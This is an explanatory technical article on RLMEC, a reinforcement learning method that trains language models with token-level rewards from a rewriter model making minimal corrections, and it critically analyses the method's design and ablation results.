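# RLMEC: reinforcement learning with token-level rewards from a model that makes minimal corrections

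## The problem with one reward for a whole answer

RLMEC (reinforcement learning with minimum editing constraint) trains large language models to make fewer reasoning mistakes. *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trains a second language model to correct wrong solutions with as few changes as possible, and uses the probability it assigns to each token as the reward for that token. The original model then learns from these rewards and from the corrected solutions, whereas the usual procedure gives it a single score for the whole answer.

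Zhipeng Chen, Kun Zhou, Wayne Xin Zhao (the corresponding author), Junchen Wan, Fuzheng Zhang, Di Zhang and Ji-Rong Wen worked at Renmin University of China and the Chinese video company Kuaishou. They posted a preprint in January 2024, revised it in June, and published the paper in August in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a volume attached to the association's annual conference.

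### How a reward trains a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token using these probabilities. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine the probabilities.

The simplest way to do this after the initial training on bulk text is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect good example outputs and raise the probability of each token in them. SFT shows the model what to copy but not what to avoid. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT updates the model token by token towards a specific response, while reinforcement learning works on whole responses and can also discourage bad ones.

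In each round of reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy model, receives a question and samples an answer. A reward model, usually a second neural network, scores the answer. An update then changes the policy model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable, and the next round uses new samples.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the form of reinforcement learning that made chatbots usable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), describes the best-known recipe, which has three steps. First, about 40 hired contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict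 which response the contractors would prefer. Finally, the researchers trained the fine-tuned model to earn high scores from the reward model. Human judges preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The reward model returned one number per response. Training also penalized the model at each token for drifting away from the fine-tuned model, but that penalty does not measure whether the token is right.

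For the last step Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), and Chen and colleagues build on the same algorithm. In simplified notation, their version of its goal is:

$$\mathcal{J}=R_1 r_1+R_2 r_2+\dots+R_n r_n,\qquad r_i=\frac{P_\theta(a_i\mid q_i)}{P_{\theta'}(a_i\mid q_i)}$$

Here $q_i$ is a question, $a_i$ is a sampled answer to it, and $R_i$ is the reward for that answer. The policy model has parameters $\theta$. The reference model, a copy made at the start and used to sample the answers, has parameters $\theta'$. The probability ratio $r_i$ is the answer's probability under the policy model divided by its probability under the reference model. Before any update the two models are identical, so the ratio is 1. If an update raises an answer's probability from 0.010 to 0.012, the ratio becomes 1.2. Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximize $\mathcal{J}$, so a positive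 reward pushes the ratio up and a negative reward pushes it down.

Maximizing this objective without a constraint would change the policy too much. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to allow several updates on the same batch of samples. PPO clips the ratio, for instance to the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so that moving beyond the range brings no further gain in the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

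What matters for RLMEC is how the reward reaches the individual tokens. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. Leaving clipping aside, the update that one answer contributes is therefore

$$R_i\,r_i\sum_{j}\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(t_j\mid q_i,t_{<j}),$$

where $t_j$ is the $j$-th token and each term of the sum is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that token more probable. A single reward, $R_i$, multiplies every term.

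### A waiter with 17 customers

An example from the paper shows the consequence. The problem asks how many customers a waiter has if he starts with 12, 15 leave and 14 new ones arrive. The intended answer is 11, although 15 people cannot leave a group of 12. Before training with RLMEC, the model wrote that the waiter has 12-15=3 customers left, then that he got 14+3=17 customers, and answered 17.

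Almost all of this is sound. The model picked the right quantities and operations in a sensible order, and 14+3 is 17. The only mistake is the missing minus sign before the first 3, and the later numbers are wrong only because of it.

Now suppose the answer receives a reward of −1. Then "The waiter has", "12-15=" and the faulty 3 all get −1, even though "12-15=" is a good way to begin. The update makes the model less likely to write any of them, because the reward doesn't distinguish the error from the text around it. Conversely, if two errors happen to cancel and the final number is right, both errors get a positive reward.

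Chen and colleagues report that a model trained with RLMEC solved this problem by adding first (12+14=26, then 26-15=11), while models trained with two other methods still wrote 12-15=3. They chose this case as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

### Two objections, and a reply

Chen and colleagues argue that sampled answers to a hard question tend to overlap heavily and differ in a few decisive words or steps, so most of the training signal falls on tokens that don't affect correctness. They say this wastes computation and obscures the signal from the tokens that matter. They add that when right and wrong answers share text, training raises the probability of that text because of the right answers and lowers it because of the wrong ones.

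*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) uses simple algebra to derive the premise of the first objection for GRPO, a successor of PPO now common in training reasoning models. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and credits each with the difference between its reward and the group's average. When the only reward comes at the end, the total reward still to come is the same at every position in the answer, so every token, including filler, gets the same credit.

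The full form of PPO partly addresses this problem. Schulman and colleagues pair the policy with a learned estimate of the reward still expected at each point in the answer, now usually called a critic. This lets credit vary from token to token. Chen and colleagues test PPO both with a critic and without one ("vanilla PPO"), and only the version without a critic gives every token an equal reward. They doubt that the critic helps much, and illustrate this with a single example in which the model is asked to complete a number series, states the rule correctly and then picks the wrong option. The version with a critic gives the early, correct tokens lower rewards than the later ones.

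The first objection is overstated, because tokens with equal rewards can still get updates of different sizes. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for GRPO in which the update to a sampled token's own score is proportional to one minus the token's current probability. A token with probability 0.99 gets an update of 0.01 times the credit, while a token with probability 0.6 gets 0.4 times the credit. Predictable filler therefore gets only small updates. The objection still holds for uncertain but irrelevant choices, such as which of two equally good phrasings to use.

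Jiang and colleagues also roughly estimate how often a uniform push is in the wrong direction. They compared it with the push from a copy of the model that received the correct answer as extra input, and the two were in opposite directions at about 40% of positions. The copy makes mistakes too, so the rate of misplaced credit could be well below 40%.

One reply to the second objection is that opposing pushes on shared text can cancel over many samples. For example, if four of eight answers to the waiter problem are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the group average is 0.5. If all eight begin with "The waiter", those words get a credit of +0.5 four times and −0.5 four times, so the net push on them is zero. If four of the answers then continue with "12-15=" and only one of these ends up right, their average reward is 0.25, so this opening gets a mild push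 downwards. The correct "-3" that follows it in one answer gets +0.5, and the faulty "3" in each of the other three gets −0.5. This credit is reasonable, because the opening is riskier than the alternatives and the slip gets a stronger downward push than the opening.

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove the general result that when several answers begin with the same text, that text in effect receives the average of their rewards. They also find that such overlaps are common in real training. Their proof assumes that every token in the batch counts equally and that each batch is used for only one update. It also covers only identical beginnings, so the same phrase after a different opening counts as different text.

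The original form of GRPO breaks the first of those assumptions, because it divides each answer's push by the answer's length. With a right answer of 40 tokens, a wrong one of 50 and credits of +1 and −1, shared text gets a net push of 1/40 − 1/50, or 0.005 per token, only because the answers differ in length. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DaGRPO*, base their version of the second objection on this form of GRPO. They argue that the opposing pushes either neutralise each other, so that the model "unlearns" valid patterns, or produce a "tug-of-war" that makes training unstable. The claim about unlearning does not follow, because a net push near zero leaves the shared text about as probable as before. The instability is the more serious worry, and it arises when the pushes do not fully cancel.

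The cancellation is often incomplete because it holds only on average. Mishra and colleagues note that the result of a single sampled answer is an unbiased but high-variance estimate of how good a token was. If a token makes no difference to the outcome, the model gets the question right half the time, and the rewards are +1 and −1, each sample pushes the token a full unit up or down. Averaged over 100 samples, the leftover push is typically about 0.1, and getting it down to 0.01 takes 10,000 samples. Mishra and colleagues also trained a model on school mathematics problems with groups of two, four and eight answers, and found that larger groups learned faster, as expected if noise limits learning. Chen and colleagues write the training goal with just one sampled solution per question, so the sum contains no second answer to the same question that could offset the first.

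Both objections are mostly about how many samples training needs. A whole-answer reward moves the model in the right direction on average, but it takes many samples to do so. An accurate reward that singled out the missing minus sign at once could require far fewer, though experiments would have to show whether it does in practice.

### Smaller units of credit

One established way to be more precise is to score each reasoning step with a process reward model. An outcome reward model, by contrast, scores the complete answer. In the waiter problem, a process reward model could mark only the first sentence as wrong, though it would still penalize "The waiter has" along with the incorrect 3. Training such a model usually requires people to label individual steps, and Chen and colleagues cite the difficulty of collecting those labels as a reason to seek another method.

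Zhao and Wen had already tried working at the level of single tokens, without reinforcement learning. *Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced FIGA, a method that learns from the difference between a weak response and an improved version of it. They sampled responses from Alpaca-7b, a small open model, and used a reward model to keep the cases where the response was poor and a much better reference response existed. ChatGPT then identified the response's faults, such as too little detail or an inaccuracy, and revised it using the reference, changing as little as it could. The revisions took about 39 edits on average, compared with 76 to turn the original into the reference. They kept the revisions close to the original because a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own.

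FIGA then marks the changed tokens using Levenshtein distance, a standard algorithm that finds the smallest set of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. It raises the probability of tokens that the revision added or substituted, with weight 1, and lowers the probability of those it deleted or replaced, with weight 0.5. Unchanged tokens get weight 0. If a revision of the waiter answer read 12-15=-3 and 14-3=11, only the signs and the final numbers would receive a training signal, which addresses both objections.

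FIGA reached a combined score of 34.9 over seven measures, compared with 31.7 for the model it started from and 33.1 for PPO, even though PPO had 84,908 training examples and FIGA had 17,333. The penalty on bad tokens contributed little of this gain, since the score was still 34.2 without it. Guo and colleagues penalised only bad tokens to which the model had given a fairly high probability (above roughly 0.55). When they penalised every deleted or replaced token, the score fell to 28.1, well below that of the starting model.

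FIGA trains on a fixed set of revised responses and gives each token one of a few preset weights, depending on whether and how the revision changed it. RLMEC also uses minimal corrections, but it trains a model to make them and uses that model's token probabilities as rewards in PPO.

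## A reward model trained to correct wrong solutions

RLMEC's reward model receives a question, the correct worked solution supplied with it (the reference solution) and a wrong solution, and rewrites the wrong solution with minimal corrections. Chen and colleagues call it a generative reward model because it produces text, but "rewriter" is shorter and describes the job better.

### Collecting corrections from Claude 2

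Chen and colleagues first run the starting model, the fine-tuned model that RLMEC is meant to improve, on the training questions and keep the wrong solutions. For question answering, the starting model is a version of Llama 2 that they fine-tuned themselves. For mathematics, it is an existing model, MAmmoTH. Using the model's own mistakes makes sense because the rewriter will later have to find mistakes of the same kind.

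They pass a sample of these wrong solutions to Claude 2, a stronger model from Anthropic, along with the question, the reference solution and a few examples written by hand. Claude 2 then does two tasks, which the paper calls error locating and solution rewriting.

For error locating, a program cuts the solution into steps at every full stop or question mark, and Claude 2 must reply with the label of the first wrong step and nothing else. The prompt includes a reminder that a solution can use a different method from the reference and still be correct. In symbols:

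$$\mathrm{RM}(p_L,\,q,\,s,\,\hat{s})\rightarrow r_t$$

Here $p_L$ is the prompt, $q$ the question, $s$ the reference solution, $\hat{s}$ the wrong solution and $r_t$ its first wrong step. Solution rewriting takes that step as a further input and produces the corrected solution $\tilde{s}$:

$$\mathrm{RM}(p_R,\,q,\,s,\,\hat{s},\,r_t)\rightarrow\tilde{s}$$

The second prompt, $p_R$, asks the model to correct the mistakes so that the solution reaches the right answer, with minimal modifications.

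Chen and colleagues illustrate both tasks with a problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The sampled solution correctly divides 48 by 2 to get 24 clips for May, but then halves 24 to get 12 clips for April. The sentence about April is the first wrong step, and in the corrected version Natalia sells 48 clips that month.

The rewriter begins as a copy of the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning on both tasks then trains it to reproduce Claude 2's outputs, a practice known as distillation. In Chen and colleagues' published code, the rewriter corrects and scores the sampled solutions before the policy model's training begins. Claude 2 is no longer needed at that point, and the researchers can read the rewriter's token probabilities directly because they run it themselves.

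The "minimum editing constraint" in the method's name is only an instruction in the prompt and a set of handwritten examples that change very few tokens. The rewriter learns to make small edits by imitating Claude 2, and its training objective doesn't count edits or penalize unnecessary ones. If Claude 2 rephrases a correct sentence, the rewriter learns to do that too.

### Turning probabilities into rewards

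The rewriter can score a solution without generating any text. A program gives it the rewriting prompt, puts the sampled solution where the correction would normally go, and reads the probability the rewriter assigns to each token. The rewriter has learned to copy correct text and change only the mistakes, so it should give correct tokens high probabilities and mistakes low ones. In the waiter problem, a correction would continue "12-15=" with a minus sign, so the incorrect 3 should get a low probability, while "The waiter has" should get a high one.

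Small edits matter because a model that had learned to write fresh solutions would phrase things differently. It would therefore give low probabilities to much of any sampled solution, right or wrong.

The reward for the $j$-th token $t_j$ is its probability minus 0.5, clipped to a fixed range:

$$R_j=\mathrm{clip}\big(P_{\mathrm{RM}}(t_j\mid p_R,q,s,\hat{s},t_{<j})-0.5,\ \alpha,\ \beta\big)$$

Clipping replaces any value below $\alpha$ with $\alpha$ and any value above $\beta$ with $\beta$. The range is −0.1 to 0 for wrong solutions and 0 to 0.5 for right ones. The following table applies the formula to made-up probabilities.

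| Rewriter's probability | Minus 0.5 | Reward in a wrong solution | Reward in a right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.48 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

RLMEC still depends on a verdict on the whole answer, because that verdict determines whether a solution's tokens get rewards or penalties. The rewriter only sets how large each token's reward or penalty is.

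In wrong solutions, the reward is nearly binary. Tokens with a probability above 0.5 get 0, and those below 0.4 get −0.1. Penalties are graded only between these thresholds. This fits the aim of leaving the sound parts of a wrong solution alone.

For a right solution, a rewriter that copies correct text should give nearly every token a probability close to 1, and hence a reward close to 0.5. This is almost the same as giving the whole answer one reward, so for right solutions RLMEC is also open to the complaint that filler receives as much credit as the decisive steps. Chen and colleagues also train the rewriter only on corrections of wrong solutions. When it scores a right solution, it is still prompted to correct mistakes, though there are none, and any correct token to which it gives a probability below 0.5 receives no reward.

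The largest penalty is a fifth of the largest reward. Keeping penalties small is reasonable, because lowering the probability of a bad token doesn't teach the model what to write instead, and in the FIGA experiments, penalizing bad tokens too broadly did more harm than good. But the imbalance fits poorly with the claim that RLMEC concentrates on mistakes. Suppose a wrong solution has 40 tokens, two of which get the full penalty, and a right solution has 40 tokens that each get 0.45. The rewards add up to −0.2 in the wrong solution and +18 in the right one. The difference in their effect on the model is smaller, because already predictable tokens produce only small updates, but right solutions can still supply much of the training signal from the rewards. The corrected solutions add a separate signal, through a term that trains the policy model to reproduce them.

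### Right reasoning, wrong letter

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rewards mainly with the number-series question from the discussion of critics, 1.25, 7.5, ____, 270, 1620. Each number is six times the one before, so the missing number is 45, option C. The sampled solution states this rule in the same words as the reference solution but then answers 65, option B.

The paper colours each token from red (negative) to green (positive) according to its reward under three methods. Plain PPO gives every token the same colour, and actor-critic PPO gives the early tokens lower rewards than the later ones. Under RLMEC, the reasoning is green and the final B is red. These are the rewards before clipping, which in training would reduce the green tokens' rewards to 0 and leave a penalty only on the B.

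The rewriter can easily find the error in this example by comparing two letters, because the sampled reasoning matches the reference almost word for word. However, the letter may not be the real fault. The solution states the rule and never applies it by calculating 7.5×6=45. The smallest edit changes B to C but doesn't add this step, so the policy model learns to name a different letter without learning to do the calculation.

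Chen and colleagues attribute the critic's low scores for early tokens to its assumption that earlier tokens influence later ones. That assumption is generally correct. In the waiter problem, starting with "12-15=" makes a mistake more likely, and a whole-answer reward can lower the probability of this opening over many samples. RLMEC penalizes tokens that need changing, so it would not penalize this opening, which the rewriter can keep while repairing the solution. The method cannot detect a sound token that tends to lead to mistakes.

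### Checks on the rewriter

Chen and colleagues compared the rewriter with Claude 2 on the question-answering tasks. Both models' corrections were much closer to the wrong solutions than the reference solutions were, and the rewriter's were slightly closer than Claude 2's. The two models' corrections reached the right answer about equally often. Chen and colleagues conclude that smaller models can easily learn the rewriting task.

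They also fine-tuned models directly on either the rewriter's corrections or Claude 2's, without token-level rewards. The resulting models' average scores differed by half a point or less for both model sizes and both kinds of task, so the two sets of corrections were about equally useful.

These checks establish that the rewriter is a good substitute for Claude 2 in writing corrections. They are weaker evidence about its token scores, because the rewriter has the reference solution in its prompt and can reach the right answer by copying the final letter or number. A direct test of the rewards would measure how often the low probabilities fall on tokens that people have marked as erroneous.

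In another experiment, Chen and colleagues paired rewriters of 7 and 13 billion parameters with policy models of both sizes. For each kind of task, they report the trained policy model's average accuracy on four test sets.

| | 7B policy, question answering | 7B policy, mathematics | 13B policy, question answering | 13B policy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B rewriter | 62.12 | 38.23 | 66.40 | 43.74 |
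| 13B rewriter | 61.32 | 37.46 | 68.61 | 44.31 |

Each policy model did best with a rewriter of its own size. Chen and colleagues suggest that two models built from the same starting model have similar probability distributions, so the rewriter's signals suit the policy model better.

Both this explanation and the simpler one, that a bigger rewriter is better, predict that the 13B policy will do better with the 13B rewriter. Their predictions differ only for the 7B policy, where the smaller rewriter leads by just 0.80 and 0.77 points. Given the sizes of the test sets, chance in which questions they contain would typically shift each average by about 0.7 or 0.8 points. Some of that variation cancels out because both models answer the same questions, but random variation between training runs adds to it. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that a small policy model gains little from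 a larger rewriter, and weak evidence that a larger one does harm.

A later result makes the harm more plausible. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) reports how often larger models, when scoring text from a 1.7B-parameter model, gave signals whose direction disagreed with a check of the answer. The rate was 30.6% for a 4B scorer, 34.7% for a 30B scorer and 50.6% for a 235B scorer. The paper's explanation is also a growing mismatch between the two models' distributions. However, those scorers were not specially trained to make corrections, and the largest was well over 100 times the size of the model it scored, whereas the 13B rewriter is less than twice the size of the 7B policy.

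### What a low probability can mean

The rewriter needs a reference solution for every question, both when it learns to make corrections and when it scores, whereas a whole-answer reward for mathematics needs only the final answer. Chen and colleagues' training sets contain worked solutions for about 118,000 mathematics questions and 16,000 others, but this requirement would be an obstacle for problems with a known answer and no written solution. A faulty reference would also lead the rewriter to penalize correct steps.

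Even with a good reference, a token's probability measures how likely the rewriter is to write it, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct. Suppose a sentence could continue equally well with "so", "then" or "now", and the rewriter gives each of them 0.33. In a wrong solution, whichever word the policy model chose would get −0.1, the same penalty as a false calculation. Training on minimal corrections guards against this by teaching the rewriter to keep the existing word. This protection depends on how reliably the rewriter copies the original solution, and the reference solution makes that copying less reliable by offering a second wording to copy. The reminder that a different method can still be correct appears in the prompt for locating errors but not in the prompt that produces the rewards.

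Recent work on models that score text when given a solution suggests that this pull can be strong. *One Teacher, Many Views* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) found that replacing one valid reference solution with another can substantially change the probabilities at the same point in the same text. *RLCSD* (2026) reports that giving the model a solution shifts the probabilities of stylistic words more than those of numbers and operators. Neither paper tested a model trained to make minimal edits, so the effect in RLMEC may be smaller.

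The rewriter's scores may also be unreliable after a solution's first mistake. During training, the rewriter predicts the tokens of a corrected solution, so the text before each token is correct. During scoring, it is given the uncorrected solution, and every token after the first mistake follows a kind of text it was never trained to continue. In the waiter problem, it has to score "14+3=17" after "12-15=3". The sum is right given the faulty 3, so the rewriter might give 17 a high probability. But the reference solution leads to 11, so it might instead give 17 a low one. Either score is defensible, but nothing in the training determines which it will be, and correct words later in the solution could also get erratic scores.

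*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures a similar effect in a model that continues another model's wrong solutions. As the faulty opening grew longer, the share of continuations that reached the right answer fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that ended in the other model's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. But when the researchers asked the same model to list the errors, 73% to 81% of those it named were genuine, regardless of how badly its continuations did. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also finds that reliability drops over the course of a wrong solution, so it trains only on the opening part.

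RLMEC could do something similar, because its rewriter also learns to name the first wrong step. The rewriting task takes that step as an input, but the reward formula leaves it out. Including it might help, because *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's scores barely reacted to errors when it was given the reference solution, and reacted much more clearly when it was given a good written critique instead. Currently, the main safeguard is the clipping, which limits the penalty for a sound token to 0.1 however low its probability.

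## Training the language model on rewards and corrections

RLMEC trains the policy model on two outputs of the rewriter, a reward for each token of a sampled solution and a corrected version of each wrong solution. Its training objective has a separate term for each output, and the paper's experiments suggest that the corrections matter more than the rewards.

### A separate weight for each token

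Chen and colleagues replace the single multiplier of a whole-answer reward with one for each token. Their update for the reward term is

$$\nabla\mathcal{J}_{RL}=\sum_i\sum_{t_j\in\hat{s}_i} r_j\,R_j\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(t_j\mid q_i,t_{<j}),\qquad r_j=\frac{P_\theta(t_j\mid q_i,t_{<j})}{P_{\theta'}(t_j\mid q_i,t_{<j})}$$

The outer sum runs over the sampled solutions and the inner sum over the tokens of each. $R_j$ is the rewriter's reward for token $t_j$, and the probability ratio $r_j$ is now for a single token instead of a whole answer.

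While the ratios are still 1, the formula for a correct solution is the same as supervised fine-tuning on that solution, with each token weighted by a reward that should be close to 0.5. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), an older method, trains a model on its own correct outputs. RLMEC's reward term therefore starts as RFT at about half strength, plus small penalties on doubtful tokens in wrong solutions.

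The formula weights each token by its own reward only. Reinforcement learning more commonly weights an action by the sum of the rewards that follow it, often after subtracting a critic's estimate of that sum, so that an action gets credit for its consequences. Suppose the faulty 3 in the waiter problem gets −0.1 and every other token gets 0. Summing later rewards would also give −0.1 to each token of "The waiter has 12-15=", and the model would become less likely to start that way. RLMEC gives those tokens 0. This choice of objective is therefore part of the reason RLMEC doesn't discourage sound openings that tend to lead to mistakes, and better token scores wouldn't fix this.

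There is a good reason not to add the rewards of later tokens to each token's own reward. In a correct solution of 40 tokens, each with a reward of 0.45, summing would give the first token 18 and the last 0.45, and a longer solution would receive more reward just for being longer. A critic could correct for this, but it would be another network to train, and the method is appealing partly because it avoids that.

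### Clipping the push

Chen and colleagues adapt PPO's clipping by replacing the product $r_jR_j$ with

$$\min\big(r_jR_j,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_j,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,R_j\big)$$

RLMEC sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 for the 7B model and 0.4 for the 13B model. The table shows four cases with $\varepsilon=0.3$, which limits the clipped ratio to between 0.7 and 1.3.

| Reward | Ratio | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Value used |
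|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.675 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.315 | 0.225 |
| −0.10 | 1.5 | −0.150 | −0.130 | −0.150 |
| −0.10 | 0.5 | −0.050 | −0.070 | −0.070 |

The formula looks like PPO's, but PPO applies it to the objective. The clipped value there is a constant with no gradient, so the push on a token stops at the limit. Chen and colleagues describe their version as a simplification that clips the coefficient of the gradient. Read literally, this caps the push on a rewarded token but never stops it. It even strengthens the push on a penalized token that has already become much less probable, from −0.05 to −0.07 in the last row. If their program applies the formula to the objective, the push stops as in PPO. The difference could matter a good deal for stability, because the literal version never stops lowering the probability of a penalized token.

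### Solutions sampled in advance

In RLMEC, the starting model writes all the solutions before the policy model's training begins, whereas reinforcement learning usually draws new samples after each round of updates. Both the paper's pseudocode and the code that Chen and colleagues published follow this order.

Training then makes a single pass over the data, in batches of 768 for mathematics and 128 for question answering. With one solution per question, that would be about 154 updates for mathematics and 123 for question answering. This arrangement needs fewer computing resources because the rewriter and the policy model never have to run together. However, the rewards only cover mistakes that the starting model made, so if the policy model starts making a new kind of mistake during training, the data won't correct it.

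### Imitating the corrections

The second term, which the paper calls "imitation-based regularization", trains the policy model to produce the corrected solution $\tilde{s}$. This gives the model a replacement for the wrong token, which a penalty can't provide. The policy model's input is only the question, as it will be after training, without the reference solution or the original mistake.

Like FIGA, RLMEC uses Levenshtein distance to find what the correction changed. Tokens that the correction added or substituted form a set $\mathcal{T}$, and the weights are

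$$w_j=\begin{cases}\gamma & \text{if } t_j\in\mathcal{T}\\ \phi\,\gamma & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight of a changed token, and $\phi$ is a factor that reduces the weight of an unchanged one. The gradient of the imitation loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{IR}=-\sum_i\sum_{t_j\in\tilde{s}_i}w_j\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(t_j\mid q_i,t_{<j})$$

The minus sign is there because training minimizes this loss but maximizes the reward objective. Both terms change the policy model by raising or lowering the probabilities of particular tokens, and their effects add up. Deleted tokens get no weight here because they don't appear in the corrected solution.

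The table shows how the terms combine for the number-series question, where the correction only changes the final answer from B to C. It assumes that the rewriter gives B a probability below 0.4 and every other token a probability above 0.5.

| Part of the solution | Sampled text | Reward | Corrected text | Imitation weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | unchanged | 0 | unchanged | $\phi\gamma$ per token |
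| Start of the last sentence | The answer is | 0 | The answer is | $\phi\gamma$ per token |
| Answer | B | −0.1 | C | $\gamma$ |

Suppose that the solution has 40 tokens, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\phi$ is 0.1. The 39 unchanged tokens have a combined weight of 3.9, almost four times the weight of the correction. But the model wrote those tokens and usually gives them high probability, so they produce only small updates. If each unchanged token has a probability of 0.99 and C has a probability of 0.2, the gradients on the tokens' own scores total about 0.04 for the unchanged tokens and 0.8 for C. So the term can concentrate on the correction even with a moderate $\phi$, as long as the rewriter has kept the model's own wording.

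Neither the paper nor the instructions published with the code give the values of $\gamma$ and $\phi$. The omission is serious because the objective has no other coefficient to balance its two terms. The upward push on C would have ten times the weight of the downward push on B if $\gamma=1$, but the same weight if $\gamma=0.1$.

"Regularization" is also an odd name for this loss term, which is supervised fine-tuning on new solutions and can teach the model things by itself. The word usually means a mild constraint that stops training from going too far, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

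### Removing the parts

Chen and colleagues tested how much each part of the method contributes by training 13B models with some parts left out. They report results on four test sets: ECQA (commonsense questions), ARC-Easy (school science), GSM8k (school mathematics word problems) and the mathematics questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The training data include other questions from ECQA and GSM8k but none from ARC or MMLU. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

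| Training | ECQA | ARC | GSM8k | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.12 | 62.46 | 56.63 | 41.27 |
| Imitation term alone | 77.85 | 64.18 | 58.56 | 43.84 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, no token-level rewards | 78.81 | 64.52 | 58.38 | 44.45 |
| Full RLMEC | 79.49 | 65.19 | 58.15 | 45.07 |
| Token-level rewards, no imitation | 74.34 | 61.32 | 7.35 | 20.12 |

The full method scores 2.86 points higher than the starting model on average across the four test sets. The imitation term alone accounts for 1.99 of these points, or about 70%. Adding reinforcement learning without token-level rewards contributes another 0.43, and making the rewards token-level adds 0.44.

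That last gain amounts to 34 more correct answers out of 6,863, with 15 more on ECQA, 16 more on ARC, 6 more on MMLU and 3 fewer on GSM8k. If the two models' results differed on 10% of the questions, chance would typically shift the total by about 26. Scores rose on three of the four benchmarks, so token-level rewards may well help a little, but one training run of each kind isn't enough to establish that. The evidence for the imitation term is much stronger because it added about 130 correct answers.

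Chen and colleagues interpret the mathematics results as a sign of overfitting. Without reinforcement learning and token-level rewards, the model did slightly better on GSM8k, whose training questions it had seen, and worse on MMLU. They conclude that the full method better balances familiar and unfamiliar tasks. But the GSM8k difference is only 0.41 points, or about five questions, and the question-answering results show the reverse pattern. If imitation alone led to overfitting, the model trained that way should have done relatively well on ECQA, the familiar set, but it trails the full method by 1.64 points there and by only 1.01 on ARC.

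Without the imitation term (bottom row), accuracy on GSM8k falls from 56.63 to 7.35. Chen and colleagues explain that with token-level rewards alone, the model has a large search space in which the correct behaviour is very difficult to find. That could explain why a model fails to improve, but it is a poor explanation for why this one got so much worse, because the starting model already solved more than half of these problems. The MMLU score of 20.12 is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, which suggests that the model often no longer gave a usable answer.

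Penalties are a more likely cause, since they shift probability to other tokens whether or not those are any better, and broad penalties had already done damage in the FIGA experiments. Neither training on right answers nor reinforcement learning normally ruins a model like this. RFT and plain PPO also lack the imitation term, yet the same model scored 55.80 on GSM8k after RFT and 53.45 after PPO. Sampling the solutions in advance may have made things worse, because there were no new ones to show that the model was breaking down. This remains a guess, since the paper gives no outputs from the collapsed model, and it doesn't explain why question answering lost less than two points under the same treatment.

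These results suggest that the imitation term produces most of the improvement and also keeps the reward term from hurting performance. They still support using the rewriter to write solutions for the policy model to imitate, but they give much weaker support for using its probabilities as rewards.

The ablation has no run with $\phi=1$, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the Levenshtein weights. In the closest comparison, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own correct solutions and the rewriter's corrections, weighting all tokens equally. That model scored 76.62 on ECQA, 63.17 on ARC, 57.39 on GSM8k and 42.81 on MMLU mathematics. Training with the imitation term alone gave scores 1.0 to 1.2 points higher on every set. Emphasizing the changed tokens may explain the gain, but the equal-weight model also trained on correct solutions, so the weights aren't the only difference.

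### Corrections followed by ordinary reinforcement learning

If the corrections are the valuable part, a method could imitate them and then use whole-answer rewards. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, tested a very similar approach in *InT*. Their method, intervention training, needs no separate rewriter. A 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, compares its own wrong solution with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement for that step only.

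They then fine-tune the model on the text before the mistake followed by the replacement step. They discard corrections that give away the final answer and keep only those from which the model reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts. Finally, they run ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO.

The first test of the corrections used 334 competition problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. When the model continued from its original wrong step, it solved 29 problems at least once in 32 attempts. It solved 80 when it continued from a correction written with the reference solution, and 47 when it wrote the correction without the reference. The share of successful attempts differed more, at 1.56% with the reference and 0.17% without it. RLMEC's need for a worked solution to every question is therefore hard to avoid, at least for a model of this size and problems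 this far beyond its ability.

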